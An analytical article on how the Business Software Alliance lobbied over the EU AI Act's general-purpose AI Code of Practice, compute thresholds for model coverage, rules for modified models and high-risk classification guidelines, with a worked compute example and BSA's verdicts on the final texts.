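# BSA (the Business Software Alliance) on implementing the EU AI Act and the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

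## Who BSA is and what the AI Act left to later rules

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which has also used the name BSA | The Software Alliance, is a trade association of companies that make software for other businesses. It is active in more than 20 markets in the United States, Europe and Asia. One of the laws it works on in Brussels is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legislators wrote many of the Act's duties in broad terms and left the detail to later documents. The best known is a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their products. BSA has lobbied the European Commission, the EU's executive body, over what the Code should require, which companies should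 fall under the Act's duties and when those duties should start.

Thomas Boué and Hadrien Valembois do most of BSA's public speaking on the Act in Brussels. Boué is Vice President and Director General for policy in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. His job includes advising member companies on legal developments and presenting the industry's views to EU and national policymakers, according to his BSA staff profile, *Thomas Boué*. Valembois, a policy director for the same region, wrote *AI Refill* (BSA, 2025), a blog post on the Act's implementation. He also spoke for BSA in July 2026, when it commented on the Commission's draft guidelines for high-risk AI (BSA, 2026).

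### Developers and builders under one roof

BSA (2026) attached a list of its 46 members to a June filing with the European Data Protection Board. OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and the Canadian company Cohere develop general-purpose models. Most of the others are better known for applications. Workday sells software for personnel departments, Zendesk for customer service, and Docusign for electronic signatures. Companies like these often license a model from a developer, perhaps train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), and build a product around it. Some members do both. Microsoft also puts OpenAI's models into its office software, and Databricks and Salesforce, which mostly sell data tools and sales software, have trained models too. Google, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list.

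OpenAI joined BSA on 3 July 2024 (BSA, 2024), four weeks before the Act entered into force. In November 2025, BSA (2025) welcomed its next big group of members, five application companies that sell travel software (Amadeus), tax software (Avalara), tools for designing industrial products (PTC), and data security and backup (Cohesity and Veeam).

All of these companies gain from rules that are clear and cheap to follow. Their interests conflict where a rule shifts cost or liability from one company to another. A firm that licenses a model needs to know what the model can and cannot do, partly to meet its own legal duties, so it benefits when the law requires the developer to provide good documentation. The developer has to do the work of producing that documentation and may give away trade secrets in it. Fine-tuning creates a similar conflict. If a customer retrains a model and the result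 does harm, the developer would like the customer to be responsible, while the customer would like the developer to remain responsible for everything the customer did not change.

In the second draft of the Code of Practice, for example, the drafters wanted model developers to make sure that firms building on a model evaluated it as rigorously as the developer had. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli objected that this amounted to an obligation on the downstream firms that the Act does not contain. Caroli also sorted the industry participants in the drafting into camps, with the developers of the most advanced models in one and the mostly small firms that build on or deploy models in another.

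BSA has argued that each company should be responsible for its own part. In remarks to Economist Impact that BSA reposted, Boué described how risks arise along the whole chain of companies, and gave the example of a firm that licenses a model and introduces bias by refining it with its own data. Valembois added in the blog post that a firm that modifies a model should be responsible only for its specific changes. OpenAI and Workday could both accept this principle, but it does not settle the hard question of where one company's part ends.

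Before the Act was adopted, BSA and other associations urged legislators to write a narrower law that focused on high-risk uses and spared general-purpose building blocks from strict requirements, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). The legislators put duties on both the high-risk uses and the building blocks.

### What the Act regulates

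The duties for general-purpose models attach to the model, whatever anyone later uses it for. They fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* gives in its current wording, every provider must

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities;
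- give firms that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes honouring the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their works against text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

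Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model is in the most advanced class, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 55, reproduced in full on Eduverse's legal reference page *General-purpose AI models*, sets further duties for developers of models in this class. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. BSA has questioned the use of computation as a measure in these rules.

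The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on how an AI system is used. Article 6 sets out two categories of high-risk AI. The first covers AI that is a product regulated under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second covers uses in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems must meet the Act's heaviest requirements short of a ban, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale.

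Annex III is the part of the Act that most affects BSA's application companies. A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on a licensed model can be the provider of a high-risk system even if it has never trained a model from scratch. BSA says its members sell AI for sensitive applications "from hiring to public services". The developer of the underlying model has duties under Article 53 whether or not any customer uses the model for recruitment.

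Article 50 adds disclosure duties that can apply to both groups. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an interactive AI system such as a chatbot, and must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, a Commission release republished in PubAffairs Bruxelles, describes these duties and announces a separate voluntary code that covers only marking and labelling.

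### Four ways of filling in the detail

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy but does not explain what a good one looks like. Four kinds of document supply this detail, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

BSA and others fought most publicly in 2025 over the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the AI Office organised the work. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it bind every provider. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. When xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, the Commission said xAI would have to prove by other means that it met the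 transparency and copyright duties.

Signing the Code brings practical advantages. The Commission has announced that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. It can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Companies that do not sign have to report what they do instead and can expect more requests for information. Officials will probably compare these alternatives with the Code. All this helps explain why a trade association would spend so much effort on a voluntary text.

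Article 56, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, also gives the Commission two powers. The Commission may approve a code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. It could also have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, which gave developers a reason to take part in the drafting. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025. The Act refers to an "approved" code and does not make clear which procedure counts as approval, but the Commission treats the adequacy assessment as enough for companies to rely on the Code.

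The European Commission alone issues guidelines, usually after a public consultation, to explain how it interprets the Act. They do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with final authority. But the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models, so a company that follows its interpretation has little reason to fear a dispute with it. In its news release *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission promised guidance on what counts as a general-purpose model, who counts as its provider, and how far the rules apply to firms that modify or fine-tune one. It published those guidelines in July 2025, eight days after the final Code. A separate set covers the classification of high-risk systems under Article 6.

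The training-data template is the form on which a provider publishes its summary of training content. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to use it, because Article 53 ties the public summary to a template from the AI Office. Article 56 also lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for the Code to cover, but the AI Office chose to draft the template itself and showed its preliminary ideas to participants in the Code process once, for written comment. Caroli regretted the gap in the Code and thought that rightsholders and industry should have struck the balance there. Because the level of detail was left to the template, companies that stay out of the Code are bound by it too.

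Harmonised standards offer a company the most legal protection. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC for AI, draft them at the Commission's request in working groups that must seek consensus. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. In practice, an authority must then show that something is wrong. Following the Code does not give a company this presumption. The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models when it received the Code in July 2025, so for now standards matter mainly to sellers of high-risk systems.

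### How the Code came about

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions in an opening consultation. About 1,000 stakeholders, including member-state representatives and outside observers, took part in the process that followed. Thirteen independent experts did the drafting as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. The AI Office selected the experts and set up four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on identifying and assessing systemic risks, one on technical measures against those risks, and one on how companies govern risk internally.

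The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written comments, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs had published a second draft by 19 December, at 66 pages, up from 36. It was also more exact, and called for companies to review their safety framework every six months instead of every year. Caroli pointed out that the Act sets no interval. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 only for providers of models with systemic risk. BSA joined ten other industry groups in asking for major changes to it.

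Caroli estimated that industry experts made up roughly a fifth of the participants, and warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy. That share is a poor guide to influence, because model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had plenary sessions, working-group meetings and written comments. This arrangement follows Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas downstream firms, civil society and the rest of industry "may support the process". OpenAI and Microsoft therefore had access to the drafters that most of BSA's application companies lacked, at least until the chairs planned extra workshops for downstream industry after the third draft. But the chairs, unlike a standards committee, did not need anyone's consent to the text, so they could adopt a measure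 that most companies opposed.

### The original calendar

The Act's duties were to begin in stages. The dates below come from the original Article 113, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, and from the earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What was to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
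| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and bans on certain practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply; EU and national supervisors should be in place |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III and transparency duties under Article 50 apply; enforcement begins |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) apply |

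Developers of general-purpose models thus had a year, from August 2025 to August 2026, in which the duties bound them but the Commission could not yet fine them. The legislators had also meant companies to have time to read the detailed rules before they had to obey them. They set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, three months before the duties it explains took effect, and 2 February 2026 for the high-risk guidelines, six months before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties took effect. The EU has since moved the dates for the high-risk duties. In the recitals to the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators blamed late standards and late preparations in the member states for a heavier burden on companies than they had expected.

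## What the Code of Practice should require

BSA responded to the first draft of the Code on 28 November 2024 (BSA, 2024) and to the third on 28 March 2025 (BSA, 2025). On 30 January 2025, it also responded to the AI Office's consultation on the training-data template. It does not seem to have published a filing on the second draft, although it later said that it had engaged "at each stage". It may have commented without publishing, since the drafters received 336 survey responses to that draft. On 26 May, BSA announced that it had co-signed a statement with other trade associations, which makes the case at more length than BSA's brief summaries of its filings.

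### Nothing beyond the Act

The filings and the joint statement share an argument, which runs in four steps:

1. A code of practice exists so that companies can show that they comply with the Act.
2. A code should therefore ask for nothing that the Act does not require.
3. The drafts asked for more.
4. The drafters should take out the excess.

The main purpose of codes of practice is to show compliance, but they have others. Recital 117, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, calls codes a "central tool" for proper compliance, on which providers should be able to rely. Under Article 56, the AI Office must also aim to have participants report regularly on what they have done and with what results. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written by the chairs and vice-chairs Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, adds the aim of giving the AI Office "sufficient visibility"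 into trends in the development and use of models. A reporting rule can serve that aim even if it doesn't help the reporting company show compliance.

Whether a code may ask for more than the Act depends partly on the words "at least" in Article 56, which can reasonably be read in two ways. The article requires the AI Office to aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which sets a minimum but no maximum. BSA could reply that "at least" concerns which duties a code covers and doesn't allow independent experts to invent new ones, and that Article 56 also requires measures on systemic risk to be proportionate.

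The dispute matters less than it seems, because much of what industry disliked was detail about existing duties. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. Under Article 56, codes are supposed to supply the "measures, procedures and modalities". Nearly any procedure in a code will therefore be missing from the Act. If the Code had to exclude procedures for that reason alone, it could only repeat the law, and companies would learn nothing from it.

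A fairer test is whether a measure is a reasonable way to do what the Act already requires. The second draft failed this test at least once, because it required signatories to publish their copyright policy, while the Act only requires them to have one. In the third draft, the drafters only encouraged publication, a change that the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thought sensible for this reason.

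The joint statement, *Putting Simplification into Action*, is less exact. Ten associations, including BSA, complained of requirements that were "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act". Their examples were mandatory third-party involvement in risk assessments, complex notification and reporting, "some copyright measures", and an ambiguous impact on downstream firms. They did not specify which copyright measures they meant or which article of the Act each example exceeded. They also combined complaints that need different answers, since a burdensome rule may still be one the Act requires. They had a good case on complexity. The safety and security section of the third draft ran to 61 pages, and the drafters wrote that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version.

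Even where a draft went too far, the drafters could make a measure optional, as they did with publishing the copyright policy, or accept other ways of reaching the same result, instead of deleting it. According to its own later summary, BSA asked for this kind of flexibility in its March filing. The third draft already included the principle that the Code should recognise a less burdensome method if a provider could show that it was at least as safe. A company can also decline to sign, though it would then face more questions from the AI Office.

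BSA made the same argument a year later about the separate code on marking AI-generated content, this time going through the draft measure by measure. In its April filing, BSA (2026) objected to a rule that signatories must offer free tools for detecting marked content. BSA argued that Article 50(2) requires providers to make AI output detectable but does not require each of them to run a detection service. This objection is precise and rests on the article's wording. BSA also asked the drafters to exclude all business-to-business and industrial uses. Article 50(2) has no such general exemption, and BSA inferred one from the article's purpose of protecting people from deception rather than from its wording.

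### Copyright and the mining exception

Training a model usually involves copying the works in the training data, and copying normally needs the rightsholder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including profit, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For material online, the opt-out should be machine-readable.

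Commercial developers rely on Article 4 because it lets them copy works without asking or paying until the rightsholder opts out. The AI Act's copyright duty refers to the same opt-out. In April 2025, when the law firm Morgan Lewis reviewed the third draft, it was still uncertain how far the exception covered the training of generative models.

BSA wanted the Code to limit copyright compliance to training data "under providers' control". The effect of this limit depends on what counts as control. A developer that runs its own web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, can make it respect opt-outs, but one that licenses a ready-made dataset may have no easy way to find out whether the compiler respected them. If choosing the dataset did not count as control, a developer could avoid the duty by having another firm do the crawling.

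The drafters cut the copyright measures from eleven to six in the third draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Rightsholders thought this diluted the measures. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen objected most to the rule that signatories' crawlers had to avoid only those sites that courts or authorities had recognised as piracy services. Because there are many pirate sites and court cases are slow, the group feared that AI companies could take nearly all books, films, music and games without paying.

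The group was right about the gap in the draft, but a code cannot permit copying that copyright law forbids, and the text and data mining exception covers only works the miner can lawfully access. A company that scraped a pirate site not yet recognised as one might have kept its commitment under the draft and still lost in court.

According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories to the final Code promise not to bypass paywalls, and their crawlers must skip sites known for publishing works without permission. The EU is to keep a list of these sites. The final text also refers explicitly to the text and data mining exception. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons welcomed this reference but found the measure telling providers to crawl only lawfully accessible works less useful.

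BSA also welcomed the reference and called the exception "well-crafted and balanced". The reference changes little in law, because only the courts can settle what the exception covers. The improvements BSA listed did not include a limit to data under the provider's control.

### Documentation, training data and trade secrets

In November 2024 BSA also asked the drafters to avoid "overly burdensome transparency requirements". This request suits BSA members that develop models more than members that license models from other companies and need the documentation.

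The third draft gathered the documentation into a single form. Signatories would keep it up to date, pass the relevant parts to firms building on the model, and give information to the AI Office on request. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that took part in the drafting, complained that providers had to disclose only "contact details" and that the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The public would have learned little from the form, but Article 53 entitles only authorities and downstream firms to this documentation, so CAIDP was asking for more than the text of the Act requires.

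The final Code keeps the form and adds a safeguard for companies. Authorities must state the legal basis for any request for information, as Andrews notes. On the day the Code was published, BSA (2025) named better protection of trade secrets and proprietary information as an improvement.

Article 53 makes providers publish only one document on training, the summary of training content. In January, BSA asked for a "more general approach" in the summary's template and for protection of trade secrets. Recital 107 of the Act gives BSA some support, since it calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed and for the AI Office to take trade secrets into account. But the recital also says the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. The summary would not do that if it were too general to show them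 whether a developer used their work.

After considering comments from 111 stakeholders, the Commission chose a middle position. Providers must describe the source and nature of public and private datasets, scraped web content, user data and synthetic data. They must also name the web domains from which they took the most content. They need not list individual works, so the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* doubts that the summary will help rightsholders much in licensing. On 1 August BSA (2025) called the template improved but said it still required detail that "may be impractical to disclose". BSA did not say which details, so the objection is hard to test.

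### Risk assessments and outside evaluators

In its November filing, BSA asked that "risk assessments and audits" be voluntary, proportionate and in line with industry practice. Taken literally, this conflicts with Article 55, which requires risk assessment for the most advanced models, so companies could not show compliance by following a code that made it voluntary. BSA may have meant only that companies should be free to choose their methods.

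BSA had a better case on audits, if "audits" means checks by outsiders. Article 55 does not require such checks, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The third draft made outside checks mandatory for many models. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, told Euronews (2025) that the draft required third-party assessment both before and after release, although the Act did not. CCIA, another technology association, also objected to "burdensome external risk assessments". Both associations later signed the joint statement with BSA.

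The argument for outside evaluation is that developers have a financial interest in finding their own models safe. The argument against requiring it is that the methods are new and few outsiders have the skill to apply them, so it may be expensive and add little. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk commitments would apply to only a small number of models and providers. The commitments don't directly affect most of BSA's members, which sell applications, and matter most to a member such as OpenAI.

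Against BSA's wishes, the final Code requires external evaluation of some models. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed this requirement and was pleased that the Code now covered a wider range of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

### What BSA made of the final Code

| Subject | BSA's request | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | BSA's verdict |
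|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Duties only for training data under the provider's control | Six measures; crawlers avoid officially recognised pirate sites | Reference to the mining exception; only lawfully accessible works when crawling | Reference welcome; chapter still "complex and burdensome" |
| Model documentation | No overly burdensome duties | One form; information for downstream firms, and for the AI Office on request | Same form; authorities must state the legal basis of a request | Better protection of trade secrets |
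| Training-data template (separate from the Code) | A more general approach; protection of trade secrets | Not part of the draft | Sources and general descriptions; no list of individual works | Improved, but still too detailed |
| Systemic risk | Voluntary and proportionate assessments and audits | Outside assessment before and after release | External evaluation of some models | Chapter still "complex and burdensome" |

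On 10 July, BSA said that the Code "appears to make welcome improvements" and partly met some of BSA's concerns, but that other provisions remained "concerning". It also wrote that the Code would become "binding" in less than a month. The Code is voluntary, and it was the duties in the Act that took effect on 2 August.

By 1 August, BSA's remaining objections were to the chapters on copyright and systemic risk. In both statements, it said the Code was better aligned with the Act's scope. It now objected mainly to the two chapters' cost and complexity, which the rule that a code may require nothing beyond the Act does not address. CCIA was harsher. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said in a press release that Andrews quotes that the final text still went beyond the Act and that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

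### Whose influence?

Some of the changes match what BSA asked for, but this does not show that BSA caused them. Nine other associations signed the same statement in May, and OpenAI and Microsoft could argue for their own positions in the workshops for model developers. The drafters dropped the duty to publish a copyright policy after the second draft, and BSA seems to have published nothing on that draft. They kept the requirement for external evaluation, although BSA and several of its allies openly opposed it. The drafters have signed a confidentiality declaration that runs until July 2030, so they cannot freely explain whose comments persuaded them.

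There is stronger evidence that industry as a whole had influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticised model developers' privileged access to the drafters in a joint 2025 report. Article 56 gives developers a larger role than other participants, and they know the technology best, but neither fact removes their advantage. The criticism applies more directly to companies such as OpenAI than to BSA, which develops no models.

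Members of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak alleged that the Commission had allowed public-transparency provisions to be removed in the last weeks of drafting, and that the final text had weaker rules on risk assessment and mitigation. In a letter that Andrews quotes, they asked why Parliament had no say on these changes when most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft. They also held that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. If a code should match the Act, as BSA argues, omitting something the Act requires is as much a fault as adding something it does not. Benifei nevertheless thought the negotiators had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright, and said providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code.

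### Which members signed

The European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Meta refused to sign. By September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. Accexible, for example, was on an earlier list but is no longer there.

Five of BSA's 46 members are among the 21 signatories: Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow. All five signed the whole Code, including the chapters that BSA called burdensome. They evidently preferred it to proving compliance another way, though they may still have found it burdensome.

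Signatories also have a continuing say in how the Code works through a task force led by the AI Office, which coordinates on guidance and technical developments. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others have joined. The task force first met at the end of January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Most of the other 41 members provide no general-purpose model and had no reason to sign. Databricks and Salesforce are not on the list either. They have duties under Article 53 only if the models they have trained count as general-purpose under the Act.

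## Who should be covered: compute thresholds, modified models and high-risk uses

The definition of a general-purpose model matters a great deal to Databricks and Salesforce. Article 3(63) of the Act defines it as a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many tasks, but companies have no simple way to check this. In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed counting a model that can generate text or images as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOP), unless there was evidence to the contrary.

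BSA objected to the compute limit in May, and Valembois called it "in essence, an arbitrary threshold". The AI Office had admitted that it would need to update the figure as technology changed, and BSA argued that companies, especially small ones, cannot plan investments or training around a changing threshold. It wanted a qualitative test, for example whether a model's core capabilities could pose the significant risks that the Act covers. In its January 2026 position paper on the proposal to amend the Act, BSA again asked for a "more capability-based approach".

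### Why the Commission counts operations

The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability in both the draft and the final version, but used it for practical reasons. Recital 98 of the Act suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on a large amount of data. Compute combines size and data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission wrote in the draft that benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, were "too immature" to classify models reliably.

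In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised the limit tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. They also added speech and video, so the rule now covers models that generate written or spoken language and models that generate images or video from text. The Commission explained that several of the small models behind the earlier figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and did not represent the models the Act should cover. Training took about 10^23 FLOP or more for all but one of the eight widely used models on its new list. The exception has 3.8 billion parameters. A model with only 600 million parameters is over the limit because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

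Calling the threshold "arbitrary" is therefore half right. The Commission derived it from a recital by a method anyone can follow, but choosing different reference models changed the result by a factor of ten in three months.

The argument about planning is weaker because it also applies to BSA's alternative. A company can calculate compute before training a model, but it can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists, and would then have to guess whether the Commission will find them risky. BSA's test also only partly matches the Act. The legal definition of a general-purpose model depends on capability but doesn't mention risk, so a general and fairly harmless model still meets it. Risk matters for the separate class of models with systemic risk.

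The final guidelines leave room for judgement beyond the compute threshold. The rules don't cover a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, but they do cover an unusually versatile model trained with less compute than the threshold.

### When a customer becomes a provider

Many more BSA members modify other companies' models than train their own. BSA wanted a company that modifies a model to count as a provider only if its changes significantly increased the model's core capabilities and risks. Under that test, a company that adjusts a model to filter email, the example BSA gave, would not count as a provider.

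In its draft guidelines, the Commission set the limit for modifiers at a third of its general threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. In the final version, it changed the limit to a third of the compute used to train the original model. It reasoned that training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently.

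For large language models of the usual design, the Commission gives an approximation: compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Suppose one firm tunes this model on 100 million tokens to filter email, and another trains it further on 25 billion tokens of engineering documents.

| Modification | Compute used | Draft limit (3 × 10^21) | Final limit (about 3.3 × 10^23) |
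|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter, 100 million tokens | 4 × 10^19 | Below | Below |
| Further training, 25 billion tokens | 10^22 | Above | Below |

The email filter in BSA's example takes about a seventieth of the compute the draft allowed, so the draft would not have made its developer a model provider. The developer could also have been exempt because the draft placed no model-provider duties on a modifier whose model was no longer general-purpose. The engineering firm would have been a better example, since the draft would have made it a provider for adding about 1% to the original compute. Under the final rule, the firm would have to train the model on about 800 billion tokens to become a provider.

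A modifier can apply the final rule only if it knows how much compute the original model took to train. AFME, the association for Europe's financial markets, complained in its *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules* that many developers don't disclose this. If a modifier can neither find out the figure nor estimate it, the final guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The engineering firm would still be below the lower limit.

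A firm that crosses the limit has to document only its own modification and account for only the data it added. This follows recital 109 and is close to Valembois's principle that a firm should answer only for its own changes. The burden is much heavier if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, because the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

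Compute measures how much training a firm did, but not what the model learned. Training a model on a hundred million tokens about breaking into computer networks would take the same 4 × 10^19 FLOP as the email filter. BSA's capability test could therefore be stricter here than the Commission's one-third compute threshold. The Commission could still act, because the threshold is only an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a firm that relies on the threshold would have little reason to check for such changes. More than a year and a half ago, in April 2025, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly.

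### How a fixed number ages

BSA was right that compute limits go out of date, but they do so mostly in companies' favour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could use slightly less than 10^22 FLOP to match a model that took 10^23 in July 2025, and the new model would fall below the Commission's limit.

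LawAI, a legal research institute, named two more causes in comments on a Californian report about frontier models. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The Commission's method leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the small one may look less capable than it is. The other is inference scaling, in which a model computes for longer when it answers. This adds nothing to the training total.

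To keep covering the same capabilities, the Commission would have to lower its threshold, which would bring more companies under the Act. LawAI concluded that regulators need some threshold, that any threshold will become obsolete, and that definitions should therefore be easy to update. The Commission can amend its guidelines without new legislation, and the revisions that BSA complained about keep the threshold useful.

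Capability tests also have problems. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supported a capability test only as an optional alternative to compute, because models soon reach the top of the scale on existing benchmarks and new ones keep replacing them. Developers that want to stay outside the rules would also have a strong incentive to score badly on a legal test deliberately.

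For now, it seems better to use a compute threshold for most cases and capability for the exceptions. This is closer to what BSA asked for than its criticism of "rigid" thresholds suggests. Its weakness is that companies have no agreed way to prove that a model is an exception.

### What a product is for

High-risk status, by contrast, depends on how a system is used. Marcelin, of the European Parliament's research service, writes that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. BSA can therefore consistently ask for a capability test for models while rejecting one for products.

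In July 2025, BSA argued that intended purpose must remain the key factor in deciding whether a system is high-risk, and that having many uses does not in itself make it so. Valembois wanted the rules to reflect "what the system is designed and used to do", but a system can be used for something it was not designed to do. Suppose a software company sells an office assistant, built on a licensed model, that is designed to draft letters and summarise reports. An employer then uploads 200 CVs and has it rank the applicants, which the company never designed it to do. The Commission treats tools for ranking candidates as high-risk where the ranking is the main basis for the decision, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

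Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, the outcome depends on how the company presents its product:

- If it offers the assistant for all kinds of work and doesn't rule out recruitment, the Commission will treat recruitment as part of the intended purpose. The company is then the provider of a high-risk system, even before any employer has ranked anyone.
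- If its terms of service exclude recruitment but its advertising shows a manager shortlisting candidates, the result is the same. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) drew attention to this rule.
- If it excludes recruitment clearly and consistently in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk when the company sells it. An employer who ranks applicants with it anyway changes its purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

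In its reply of 15 July, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA wrote that these paragraphs, together with a later one, "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". It asked the Commission to take contract terms and acceptable-use policies into account, and to give examples of limits that are clear enough. It also wanted any high-risk use a customer makes of a general-purpose system to count as a change of purpose, which would make the customer the provider.

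In September, BSA went further in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), arguing that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use and that the Commission had therefore turned intended purpose into a "capability test". This overstates what the draft guidelines require. A company must describe the limits on a system's use clearly and consistently, but it need not make the forbidden use impossible.

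BSA has a better argument in the definitions. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The Commission points out in the draft that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" lies outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it relies on whether a high-risk use is "reasonably foreseeable" to bring that use within the intended purpose. If a company never mentions recruitment, it is not obvious that it has specified recruitment as a use. But a company that advertises its assistant for every office task implies that customers can use it for recruitment, and the Commission is right to hold it to that.

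BSA's own rule would instead cover too few systems. In July it wrote that the provider of a general-purpose system cannot meet the high-risk criteria when it puts the system on the market. Taken literally, this would mean that a general assistant is not high-risk even if its maker advertises it to recruiters, although advertising is part of the evidence of intended purpose under Article 3(12).

### Exemptions and components

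Article 6(3) exempts some systems used in sensitive areas from the high-risk duties, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. BSA wanted the Commission to apply this exemption to software that decides whether applicants have the experience required for a job, as long as a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results. That is generous, because such software may determine which applications a busy recruiter reads carefully. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, and judging a person's work experience from a CV may well count as profiling.

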